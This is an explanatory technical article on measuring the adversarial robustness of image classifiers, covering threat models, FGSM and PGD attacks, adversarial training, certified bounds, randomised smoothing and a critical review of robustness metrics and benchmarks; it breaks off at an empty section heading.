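# Evaluating the robustness of deep models: metrics, fair comparison of attacks and defences, and tests for reinforcement learning agents

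## What a robustness evaluation measures

In machine learning, robustness is the degree to which a trained model's outputs stay correct when its inputs change a little. High accuracy on ordinary test data does not guarantee robustness. An image classifier can label nearly every photograph in a test set correctly and still mislabel the same photographs after a change that no person would notice. In a well-known demonstration from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint pattern to a photograph, and GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, gave the photograph a different label. The pattern was about as strong as the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

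Some evaluations test inputs changed by blur, snow or sensor noise, but most work in the field considers an adversary who chooses the change on purpose. This is partly for security and partly because random testing can miss rare failures. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, point out that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a test of a million random trials has less than a 0.1% chance of catching the failure. An adversary who searches for the failure may well find it, and if a strong adversary cannot, random inputs probably will not trigger one either.

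### Adversarial examples and threat models

Write f for the classifier, x for an input and y for its correct label. An adversarial example is an input x′ that satisfies two conditions, which Guo, Bao and colleagues (2021), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness*, state as

f(x′) ≠ y, subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The bars denote the size of the change, and ε is the budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The definition assumes that a change within the budget does not alter the true class, so y is still the correct label for x′. It also requires a correct label for the original input. A classifier's test set provides these labels, but a reinforcement learning agent, which acts over many steps, does not have them.

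Papers differ on whether x must be classified correctly before the attack, and this changes the attack success rate. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 test images right, and 45 right under attack. Its robust accuracy is 45%. The attack success rate is 50% if only the 90 images count. It is 55% if all 100 count, because the ten images the classifier already got wrong count as successes without being changed.

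A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, what the attacker may change, and what the attacker knows. An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one, as when a malware author needs a malicious file to be classified as harmless. Carlini and colleagues insist on a stated threat model because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false. If a defence claims to withstand one kind of change, a successful attack that uses another kind is useful to know about but does not refute the claim.

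A white-box attacker knows the complete model, including its weights and defences. A black-box attacker lacks the weights and can at most send inputs and read the outputs. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) also describes a grey-box level between these two and a no-box level below them, where the attacker cannot even query the model. Evaluations usually assume white-box access because it permits the strongest attacks. This choice also follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which says that a designer should assume the enemy knows the system.

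### Norms and budgets

The size of a change depends on the norm that measures it. Four are in common use:

- ℓ0 counts the entries that changed (for colour images, often the pixels).
- ℓ1 adds up the absolute changes.
- ℓ2 is the ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes.
- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single entry.

If an attacker changes 100 values by 0.1 each, the same change measures 100 in ℓ0, 10 in ℓ1, 1 in ℓ2 and 0.1 in ℓ∞.

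The standard budget for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour images in ten classes, is 8/255 in ℓ∞. An 8-bit image stores each red, green and blue value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and evaluators usually divide by 255 so that values run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker change every colour value of every pixel at once, each by up to 8 levels in either direction, or about 3% of the range. The result must still be a valid image, so a value of 3 can fall only to 0. Some papers write the same budget as 0.031 or 8. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness testing, still used this budget.

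A perturbation budget in one norm has no exact equivalent in another. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 can change all of them by that amount. This gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. But an attacker with that ℓ2 budget can change a single value by half its range, which exceeds the ℓ∞ budget.

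None of these norms closely matches human perception or the options of a real attacker. Carlini and colleagues concede this but defend the norms as a minimum test, because a model that fails against small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones, though passing does not prove that it will withstand them.

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attacks, separates fixed-budget attacks, which search for the worst error within a given norm budget ε, from minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest change that causes any error. Fixed-budget attacks yield a success rate at one budget, while minimum-norm attacks yield a distance for each input. Evaluators often summarise these distances by the median, the budget at which half the attacks succeed. The distances are more informative than a single success rate because robust accuracy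 at any ε is the share of inputs whose smallest adversarial distance exceeds ε, so one run gives a whole robustness curve. Neither kind of attack is guaranteed to find the optimum.

### Two gradient attacks

Most white-box attacks use gradients, as training does. Training computes a loss L, which is large when the network's output is wrong, and uses its gradient with respect to the weights θ to adjust them so that the loss falls. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the input, and changes the input so that the loss rises.

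The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues does this once:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

One forward pass through the network gives the loss, and one backward pass gives its gradient with respect to every pixel value. The method moves each value by the full budget ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. If the loss were a linear function of the input, no other change within the ℓ∞ budget could raise it more. Linearity also suggests why tiny changes work. With n input values and weights of average size m, a linear unit's output shifts by ε·m·n, so many invisible changes add up to a large one as n grows. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues made one of their networks misclassify 89.4% of the test images with a budget of 0.25.

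Deep networks are not linear, though, and the gradient at x describes the loss only close to x. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
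3. Move every value by a step size α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Project the result back: clip each value to within ε of the original and to the valid range of pixel values.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, and perhaps restart the whole search from new random points.

For a budget of 8/255, PGD typically uses a step size of 2/255 and 7 to 100 iterations. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images and found that the searches ended at different points with very similar losses. From these results, they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better.

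### Adversarial training

The same attacks can serve as a defence. Adversarial training picks weights that minimise the loss on the worst permitted version of each input:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximisation is an attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training. For each batch of images, the trainer runs an attack on the current network, replaces the originals with the perturbed images, keeps the correct labels, and updates the weights.

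Goodfellow and colleagues trained on a mix of clean and FGSM images, and the error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. That drop overstates the defence's robustness. Mądry and colleagues later found that networks trained on FGSM at large budgets overfit to that attack and had no resistance to PGD, and they trained on PGD instead.

Adversarial training remains the main empirical defence, but it is far from solving the problem even on small images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected 98 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, all tested with perturbations of up to 8/255. They average 87.49% clean accuracy and 53.44% robust accuracy, and the most robust model reaches 93.6% and 75.28% respectively. Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy, by an average of 7.92 points across the 41 models with a published result for the same architecture under ordinary training.

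### Attacks bound robustness from above, proofs from below

Mądry and colleagues tested one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with attacks of increasing strength, all with the same perturbation budget. It classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. The network's true robust accuracy, the share of images for which no permitted change causes an error, does not depend on the attack. These results show only that it is at most 45.8%, and a better attack could lower that bound.

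Accuracy under attack is always an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy. One successful attack shows that an input is vulnerable, but a failed attack may mean either that the input is safe or that the search was poor. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which studies text classifiers, therefore recommends that evaluators report failed attacks together with the search procedure that produced them.

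The upper bound can be far above the true robustness. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, appeared to cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) then introduced three new attacks, which found adversarial examples for 100% of the images tried on distilled networks. Evaluators usually look for vulnerabilities that existing attacks miss by using an adaptive attack, which is designed against the particular defence.

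A certificate works from the other side. It is a proof that no change within the budget alters the output for a given input, so the share of test inputs that are both correct and certified is a lower bound:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

Lower bounds can be loose too. Exact verification of a large network is usually impractical, so most methods compute a region that is guaranteed to contain every possible output but is larger than necessary. Interval bound propagation, for example, passes a box of possible values through the network one operation at a time. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives a two-variable system in which an input disturbance of size ε never pushes the state further than about 4.7ε from the origin, but the computed box grows by roughly a fifth at every step and extends beyond 20,000ε after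 50 steps. A network may therefore be robust even if a method fails to certify it.

When the two bounds lie far apart, the true value may be anywhere between them. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), which studies networks that label every pixel of an image, found that the gap widened as the budget grew, partly because certificates loosen and partly because attacks overestimate robustness. The bounds must also apply to the same model, norm and budget. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) plots certified accuracy in ℓ2 alongside accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack, so the two curves do not bound the same quantity.

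### A certificate from random noise

Randomised smoothing shows how a lower bound can be had for a network far too large to verify exactly. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier f and build a second one, g. To classify x, g adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to x many times over, runs f on each noisy copy, and returns the most frequent class. If f returns that class with probability p > ½, then g returns it for every input within an ℓ2 distance of

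R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and R is about 0.64.

The proof finds the worst f compatible with p. Shifting the input by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the f that loses most from the shift has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Its top-class probability drops to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ). In the example, a shift of 0.3 lowers this probability from 0.9 to about 0.75, and a shift of 0.64 lowers it to one half, where another class can take over. Every other f with the same p does at least as well, so the guarantee requires no knowledge of the network's internals. *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) writes R as a lower bound on the smallest adversarial distance, which minimum-norm attacks approach from above.

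Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the top class and 100,000 fresh ones to find a lower bound on p with 99.9% confidence, which they put into the formula. If the bound is not above one half, the procedure abstains. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photographs, this took 110 seconds per image and certified 49% accuracy at radius 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. Larger radii need more noise, which lowers accuracy on clean images. The model used for radius 0.5 had 67% clean accuracy, and the one used for radius 3.0 had 44%.

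The guarantee applies only to g, and f without the noise may still be fragile. It covers only the images that were certified, not future ones. It is also measured in ℓ2. On a CIFAR-10 image, a radius of 0.64 covers changing all 3,072 values by the same amount only up to about 2.9/255 each, well below the standard ℓ∞ budget.

### Three questions, three protocols

People run robustness evaluations to learn how robust a model is, which of several attacks is strongest, or which of several defences is best. A test set-up that suits one of these purposes can give misleading results for another.

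To learn how robust one model is, the evaluator wants the tightest available upper bound on its robust accuracy, and can use any attack within the threat model, however slow or specialised. This bound comes from taking the most damaging attack on each input rather than the best attack on average. If two attacks each fool 30 of 100 correctly classified images, with no overlap, the better attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 70%, but the two together show that it is at most 40%.

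A fair comparison of attacks requires testing them under the same conditions. Cinà and colleagues found that papers proposing new attacks had tested them on different models, with different implementations, and with different numbers of forward and backward passes. An attack that wins with ten times the computation may do so only because of it. Giving each attack the same number of iterations does not equalize computation, because some attacks make two passes per iteration and others add restarts or tune their own settings as they run.

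Comparing defences is harder, because each measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, and its gap from the true value is unknown and may differ between defences. Suppose defence A scores 60% under a standard attack and B scores 50%, while their true robust accuracies are 30% and 45%. The standard attack ranks them in the wrong order, perhaps because A distorts the gradients that the attack relies on. A fair ranking requires the same threat model for both and a serious attempt to break each one, which may take a different attack for each. It also requires clean accuracy, because a network that returns the same class for every input never changes its answer but is right on only one CIFAR-10 image in ten. Mądry and colleagues saw small networks collapse into this behaviour under adversarial training.

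## Choosing metrics beyond accuracy under attack

Robust accuracy does not measure how confident a model is when it fails, how much a defence reduces performance on clean inputs, or where in the network a small change grows into an error. Guo and colleagues tried to fill these gaps with a framework of 23 metrics (by their count; their list has 24 rows). It appeared as a preprint in 2021 and in the journal *Pattern Recognition* in 2023. Six metrics describe the test data, covering how widely the perturbed images activate the network's neurons and how visible the perturbations are. The others describe the model's behaviour, such as its accuracy and confidence, or its structure, such as the distance from an image to the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes.

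Guo and colleagues computed the 23 metrics for defended and undefended networks. Their results test the metrics as well as the defences, because a robustness metric should at least rank a network that fails on every attacked image below one that fails on only half, and some of the 23 do not.

### Metrics of the test data

Software testers measure how much of a program's code their tests run, and neuron coverage carries the idea over to networks. For k-multisection neuron coverage, the tester records each neuron's lowest and highest output on the training set and divides that range into k equal sections (Guo and colleagues use 100). A section counts as covered if at least one test input puts the neuron's output there:

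coverage = covered sections, summed over all neurons / (k × number of neurons).

With two neurons and k = 4, a test set that reaches three sections of one neuron and two of the other has a coverage of 5/8. Neuron boundary coverage measures activation outside the training range. It is the number of neurons that some input drives above their range, plus the number that some input drives below it, divided by twice the total number of neurons.

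Coverage can help a tester decide whether a test set is too narrow. If the images leave most sections untouched, other kinds of input may be worth trying. But the formula contains no labels, so an unusual input can raise coverage whether the network gets it right or wrong. Adding inputs also never lowers coverage, so only test sets of equal size are comparable.

In Guo and colleagues' tables, boundary coverage follows robustness to some extent. Under PGD in ℓ∞, it is 27.8% for an undefended CIFAR-10 network and 6.2% for the best defended one, probably because a successful attack drives neurons to outputs they never produced in training. However, measuring this coverage requires running the attack, which already gives the robust accuracy directly. Guo and colleagues also conclude that ℓ∞ attacks cover more of a network than ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacks. Their multisection figures support this only for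 the two undefended networks. For all eight defended ones, PGD in ℓ1 or ℓ2 reaches higher coverage.

Studies of coverage itself are discouraging. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, found that raising coverage does not help make a network more robust. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) reviews this and related work. The coverage metrics correlate with one another, so computing several adds little. Harel-Canada and colleagues also found fewer test inputs when their search took coverage into account.

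The other data metrics concern visibility. Average ℓp distortion is the mean, over the successful adversarial examples, of

‖x′ − x‖ₚ / ‖x‖ₚ.

Average structural similarity compares the brightness, contrast and structure of the original and adversarial images, with 100% meaning they are identical. Perturbation sensitivity distance divides the change at each pixel by the standard deviation of the surrounding pixels, because people notice a speck in a clear sky sooner than one in foliage. An evaluator can use these metrics to choose between two attacks that succeed equally often, or to check that a perturbation budget leaves the images recognisable and their labels valid.

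In Guo and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, ℓ∞ attacks are more perceptible than ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, although the paper states the reverse. On the undefended network, the average distortion is 0.7% for PGD in ℓ1, 1.9% in ℓ2 and 5.4% in ℓ∞. Structural similarity falls in the same order, from 99.9% to 99.1% to 95.2%, and the sensitivity distance rises from 2.9 to 22.7 to 59.1. All four defended networks show the same pattern. On ImageNet, the ℓ1 perturbations are again the least visible by every measure, and the ℓ∞ perturbations are less visible than the ℓ2 ones only on the undefended network, by two of the three measures.

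Neither order reveals much about the norms themselves. A fixed-budget attack tends to use its whole budget on any network, which is why the ℓ2 distortion is 1.9% for all five CIFAR-10 networks. The usual ℓ∞ budget allows about 3.5 times the Euclidean distance of the usual ℓ2 budget, and most of the defended networks show a distortion of 6.1% under ℓ∞, which is roughly the same multiple of 1.9%. The comparison may therefore reflect little more than the evaluator's choice of budgets.

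### Accuracy, confidence and the cost of a defence

The framework's central behavioural metric is accuracy under white-box attack. Guo and colleagues define it as

(1/n) Σ 1[f(x′) ≠ y],

where 1[·] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This formula counts errors, while their table reports the share of images classified correctly. A reader who applied the formula to the table would take the undefended network's 0.0% for perfect robustness.

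The table below lists their accuracies and two boundary distances, which the next part explains. The CIFAR-10 network is a ResNet-18 and the ImageNet network is a ResNet-50, two sizes of a common image classifier. PAT is adversarial training with PGD. TRADES penalises differences between the outputs on clean and perturbed images. ALP pulls the raw outputs for each clean image and its perturbed version closer together. AWP perturbs the weights as well as the images during training. AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks.

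| Network | Clean accuracy | Under PGD (ℓ∞) | Under AutoAttack | Random-direction distance | Attack steps to error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 89.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| CIFAR-10, PAT | 78.7% | 35.1% | 34.5% | 9.3 | 46.9 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 75.8% | 36.7% | 35.5% | 9.0 | 46.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ALP | 74.5% | 39.8% | 37.7% | 9.1 | 48.3 |
| CIFAR-10, AWP | 79.9% | 55.5% | 50.3% | 10.0 | 61.0 |
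| ImageNet, undefended | 82.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.2 | 2.2 |
| ImageNet, PAT | 74.2% | 5.5% | 0.2% | 18.1 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet, TRADES | 40.6% | 4.4% | 0.1% | 26.1 | 19.9 |
| ImageNet, ALP | 56.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 45.2 | 3.0 |

These results are dated, since AWP's 50.3%, the best in the comparison, is below the average in Bunzel's 2026 collection. The table also contradicts the accompanying text, which ranks TRADES first on small datasets for almost all attacks. On CIFAR-10, AWP leads under every white-box attack, and ALP also beats TRADES under ℓ∞ PGD and AutoAttack.

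The black-box results for the boundary attack, which sees only the predicted label, also need careful interpretation. Every CIFAR-10 network scores 0.0% under this attack, including the AWP network that keeps 50.3% under AutoAttack. The boundary attack starts from a heavily changed image that the model already misclassifies and then shrinks the change. It nearly always ends with some adversarial example, so its success rate means little unless the evaluator discards the examples that exceed the budget. The zeros are most likely the result of counting those examples as successes.

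Confidence metrics describe a model's errors under attack. The average confidence of the adversarial class is the mean probability that the model gives to its wrong answer, and a companion metric averages the probability it gives to the true class. Both could help in deciding whether to add a rule that rejects low-confidence answers. If a model's wrong answers under attack mostly have confidence below 60% and its correct answers have confidence above 90%, a threshold between the two would send most of the inputs it gets wrong to a person. But an attacker who knows the threshold can aim for confidence above it, so the rule needs to be tested against such attacks.

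Average confidence scores are poor metrics for ranking models because they cover only the successful attacks. If one model fails on 3 of 100 images with an average confidence of 99%, and another fails on 90 with an average of 60%, the first model looks worse by this metric. Guo and colleagues treat high confidence in wrong answers as evidence that adversarially trained networks are still vulnerable "from a more rigorous perspective". High confidence is evidence about how these networks fail, while robust accuracy already measures how often they fail.

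Another family compares a defended network with the same network before the defence. Classification accuracy variance is simply the change in accuracy, which on clean CIFAR-10 images is −10.7 points for PAT and −9.5 for AWP. Two further metrics split that change:

change in accuracy = share of images repaired − share of images broken,

where a repaired image is one that only the defended network gets right, and a broken image one that only the undefended network gets right. A fall of 10.7 points could mean 11.7% broken and 1% repaired, or 25.7% broken and 15% repaired. Someone replacing a model in service would want to know which, since the second case changes the outcome for four users in ten. For ImageNet the side effects alone might settle the matter. TRADES costs 41.7 points of clean accuracy there and leaves 0.1% under AutoAttack.

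Classification confidence variance measures how much a defence changes a network's confidence on images classified correctly both with and without it. The metric averages the absolute change in the true class's probability, so an increase in confidence scores the same as an equal decrease. Guo and colleagues found larger changes in more robust networks, which is a reason to recalibrate any confidence threshold after adding a defence.

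### Distance to the decision boundary

Robust accuracy depends on how far images lie from the decision boundary, which is a reason to measure that distance directly. Guo and colleagues do this with a metric called empirical boundary distance. They choose a set of random directions at right angles to one another, move the image along each until the prediction changes, and keep the shortest distance. They then average this distance over images, and a larger average is supposed to mean a more robust model.

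The metric works as intended on CIFAR-10, rising from 3.5 for the undefended network to between 9.0 and 10.0 for the defended ones, but not on ImageNet. There, the undefended network fails on every image under PGD, yet its distance is 35.2, nearly twice the 18.1 of the adversarially trained network. ALP has the largest distance, 45.2, but classifies only 0.4% of images correctly under PGD.

High-dimensional geometry may explain this. Suppose the boundary near an image is flat and lies at Euclidean distance d. Moving at an angle φ to the shortest path reaches it after a distance d / cos φ. In n dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to that path, with cos φ typically around 1/√n. An ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so the typical random route is about 390 times longer than the direct one. Taking the shortest of many random routes shortens the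 distance only a little. The boundary can therefore be far away in nearly all directions but very close in the few that an attacker would find. The metric is suited to evaluating robustness to random noise, which is what Guo and colleagues recommend it for.

The second distance uses an iterative gradient attack instead of random directions, and counts how many steps of 0.0005 the attack needs to change the prediction. Each step moves a pixel value by at most 0.0005, so the count multiplied by 0.0005 is an upper bound on the ℓ∞ distance. On CIFAR-10, the attack needs 8.6 steps on average for the undefended network, a change of at most 1.1/255, and 61.0 for the AWP network, at most 7.8/255. On ImageNet, it needs only 2.2 steps for the undefended network, the fewest in the table, even though that network has the second-largest random-direction distance. Counting steps is a crude minimum-norm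 attack, and the results can guide the choice of budgets at which to test.

The average number of steps to the decision boundary can rank models differently from accuracy at a single attack budget. On ImageNet, TRADES averages 19.9 steps and PAT averages 3.9, but TRADES has slightly lower accuracy under PGD (4.4% compared with 5.5%). The average can rise because some images move far from the boundary or because many move a little, and neither change necessarily moves more images beyond the budget used in the test.

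A third approach does without both attacks and random directions. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *ROBY*, feed clean images through a network and look at the features, the list of numbers that the network computes just before its output layer. In a robust network, they argue, images of one class should cluster tightly and the clusters should lie far apart. For each pair of classes i and j, their algorithm computes

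score = spread of i + spread of j − distance between the centres of i and j,

where the spread is the average distance of a class's images from its centre, and then averages over all pairs. A smaller score should mean a more robust model. (Their printed formula uses the same symbol for compactness, which would reverse the sign; the algorithm has the version that makes sense.)

The score is fast to compute, taking 202 milliseconds per model on CIFAR-10 against 31,481 for PGD. Across ten undefended networks on each of three datasets, it correlated strongly with PGD's success rate, at between 0.89 and 0.98. But a robustness metric mainly has to detect whether a defence works, and the score barely does. Adversarial training improved ResNet101's score on clean CIFAR-10 images only from 0.2088 to 0.2061, and worsened MobileNetV2's from 0.3480 to 0.3567. The differences between architectures are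 far larger, so an adversarially trained SqueezeNet, at 0.6003, is rated less robust than an undefended LeNet, at 0.5171. The scores separate defended from undefended networks better when Chen and colleagues compute them on adversarial examples, but generating those examples requires an attack.

A simple bound gives a reason to expect this. Let g be the distance from an image's features to the boundary in feature space, and suppose that a unit change in the input moves the features by at most K. An attacker then needs to change the input by at least g/K to cross the boundary. The clusters of clean images carry some information about g but none about K, the sensitivity that an attacker exploits.

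The attack used as the reference was also questionable. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, PGD fooled one undefended network only 65.6% of the time, whereas earlier work had reported 100% for undefended networks. If a score correlates highly with the results of a weak attack, it may only predict which networks are hard for that attack to fool.

### Slopes, neurons and the path of an attack

Some metrics look at how strongly a network reacts to a change, whether or not the prediction flips. Empirical noise insensitivity is the average, over perturbed copies μ of each image within a budget, of

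|L(x, y) − L(μ, y)| / ‖x − μ‖∞,

the change in loss per unit of perturbation. Despite the name, a lower value means a stronger model. The copies can come from blur, Gaussian noise or an attack, so a developer could use the metric to see which kind of change disturbs the network most and add that kind to the training data. As a measure of robustness it has an obvious flaw, which is that a network returning the same output for every image gets a perfect score of zero.

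Neuron sensitivity measures how much an attack changes the output of a neuron inside the network. It is the absolute difference between the neuron's outputs for a clean image and its adversarial counterpart, divided by the number of values in the output and averaged over all such pairs. Plotting it layer by layer indicates where a small change in the input begins to grow, and so which layers a designer might alter or regularise. Guo and colleagues recommend using it and neuron uncertainty, the variance of a neuron's output, to adjust a model's structure.

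Raw sensitivity values do not support comparisons between models. In a network of ReLU units, which output the larger of zero and their input, halving all the weights and biases feeding one layer and doubling the weights leading out of it does not change the function the network computes. Its robust accuracy therefore stays the same, but that layer's sensitivity halves.

Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, studied how PGD attacks progress step by step. He trained a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, which contains greyscale pictures of clothing, once on clean images and twice adversarially, with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. For 3,000 correctly classified test images per model, he ran 20 steps of PGD and recorded the loss, the alignment between successive gradients (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular), and the step at which the prediction first became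 wrong.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.1 | Robust accuracy at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 91.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

Under attacks with a budget of 0.1, the two adversarially trained models had similar loss curves, ending at 0.388 and 0.440, and similar robust accuracy, at 72.98% and 75.26%. At a budget of 0.2, their robust accuracy differed by 60 points. The comparison shows that measurements at one budget can miss a collapse at another. Durgule concludes that loss curves do not reliably distinguish strong models from weak ones, but one would expect similar curves at a budget where the models have similar accuracy.

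His data on gradient alignment support a stronger conclusion, that alignment is not a general measure of robustness. At the first step, with a budget of 0.1, alignment averaged 0.758 for the model trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2, although the two models are almost equally robust at that budget. The experiment used one small network and one easy dataset, but a single counterexample is enough to show this.

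Durgule found that the step of first failure separated the models best. This follows partly from how the measure is defined because, apart from restarts, the images that survive all 20 steps are the ones that robust accuracy counts. The rest of the distribution gives some information about how quickly the other images fail. The step count does not measure distance, since each step was a quarter of the perturbation budget and an attack can reach the edge of the permitted region within a few steps and then move along it. The count might help an evaluator decide how many iterations an attack needs. If images are still failing at step 20, the attack should run longer.

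### Averages and single scores

Evaluators with twenty or more metrics may want to combine them. DEEPSEC, a platform that Ling and colleagues published in 2019, included 16 attacks and 13 defences, with ten metrics for attacks and five for defences. Guo and colleagues took several of their metrics from DEEPSEC, including those for the side effects of a defence. Ling and colleagues ranked defences partly by their average accuracy over all the attacks.

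Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform*, objected that security depends on the worst case. Suppose four attacks leave defence A with accuracies of 90%, 90%, 90% and 0%, and defence B with 60%, 60%, 60% and 50%. A has the better average, 67.5% against 57.5%, but an attacker would use the fourth attack, and A would fail on every input. In DEEPSEC's results for CIFAR-10, a weak form of adversarial training had the best average, although stronger attacks had already shown it to be less robust than Mądry and colleagues' version.

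The DEEPSEC average also mixed threat models in a way that matches no real attacker. Carlini explains that a score of 60% describes an attacker who chooses at random between ℓ∞ (half the time), ℓ2 (45%) and ℓ0 (5%), then picks a random attack of that type, and fails 60% of the time. Some of the attack budgets were also meaningless. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn any image uniform grey, so the original label no longer applies.

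Other faults were in the measurements, and no choice of metric would have fixed them. Ling and colleagues described their test as white-box, but they generated the adversarial examples on undefended models and then used them against the defended ones. At a budget of 0.3, their FGSM fooled an MNIST model 30.4% of the time, while Carlini's implementation fooled the same model 66% of the time. When he ran their version 16 times, the success rate had a standard deviation of 6.8 points, enough to account for many of the differences between attacks that they reported without error bars. They also changed the published adversarial training method by using a smaller network, mixing clean images into the training data, and training for 20 epochs instead of 83.

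Comparing success rates can mislead when their denominators differ, as Carlini's example shows. Against one defence, a single-step attack appeared to succeed 39% of the time and its iterative version, which is known to be stronger, only 16.3%. The first rate covered only the 134 images that had already fooled the undefended model, while the second covered all 1,000. The single-step attack succeeded on about 52 images and the iterative one on 163.

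Guo and colleagues avoided the worst of this by attacking each defended network directly and reporting each attack in its own column. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *CANARY*, went back to single scores but replaced the plain average with item response theory, a method from educational testing. An examiner who wants to compare pupils should not weigh all questions equally, because some are harder and some separate strong pupils from weak ones better. In a common version of the theory, a pupil of ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

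1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply it discriminates. A statistical procedure estimates all the abilities and question parameters together. In Canary the models take the place of the pupils and the results under attack take the place of the answers. Sun and colleagues tested 15 ImageNet models with 12 white-box and 12 black-box attacks and fed 26 metrics into the scoring.

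The method assumes that one underlying ability explains all the results and that, given this ability, the results are independent. Both assumptions are questionable here. *CANARY* ranks a vision transformer 13th of 15 against white-box attacks and 5th against black-box attacks, where 15th is best, so a single ability score would hide a large difference. The method also counts similar attacks as separate evidence, such as PGD and the closely related iterative FGSM, whose average misclassification rates are 96.4% and 96.9%.

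Combining metrics also makes the score hard to interpret. White-box attacks fooled ConvNeXt 91.6% of the time and DenseNet 96.1%, yet ConvNeXt's white-box score is 0.31 and DenseNet's is 0.67. The other metrics must explain the reversal, but a user who sees only the scores would pick DenseNet, which fails more often. The scale is also relative. EfficientNetV2 has the top white-box score, 1.00, even though attacks fooled it 82.1% of the time. Item response theory gives little weight to an attack that defeats every model, because such an attack reveals little about how the models differ. For security, however, that attack is the most important result. DeepFool, a minimum-norm attack, comes close to this, with an average misclassification rate of 99.9%.

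Sun and colleagues also adjust the perturbation size for each attack, raising it until the misclassification rate stops climbing. This lets every attack reach its full strength, but the resulting scores are not tied to a single perturbation budget. They are most useful for a rough comparison of ready-made models. They are less useful for choosing a defence, and the Canary project's website lists its defence metrics as planned work.

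### Which metrics measure robustness

Two kinds of metric from this collection measure robustness itself. One is accuracy under the most damaging attack on each input. The other is the smallest adversarial distance an attack can find, which the number of attack steps approximates. Both are upper bounds on the true values. A comparison of defences should also report clean accuracy and the repaired and broken shares, to measure what is given up for robustness.

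Noise insensitivity, neuron sensitivity, gradient alignment and confidence on adversarial inputs help explain a result, but each can change while robust accuracy stays the same. Random-direction distance shows how well a model tolerates random noise, which is a different property from robustness to attack. Coverage and visibility describe the test images. ROBY's score could at most suggest which undefended networks to test first.

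The explanatory metrics are most useful when their results conflict with the accuracy. Suppose a defended network keeps 60% accuracy under PGD, but the perturbations change its inner-layer activations as much as they change those of the undefended network. The defended network's last layers may be correcting the disturbance, or PGD may have missed errors that a stronger attack would find. An evaluator can check by attacking again with more steps, a different loss or a method that uses no gradients, and should report the lower accuracy if one of these attacks succeeds.

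## Testing across perturbation sizes, perturbation types and natural corruptions

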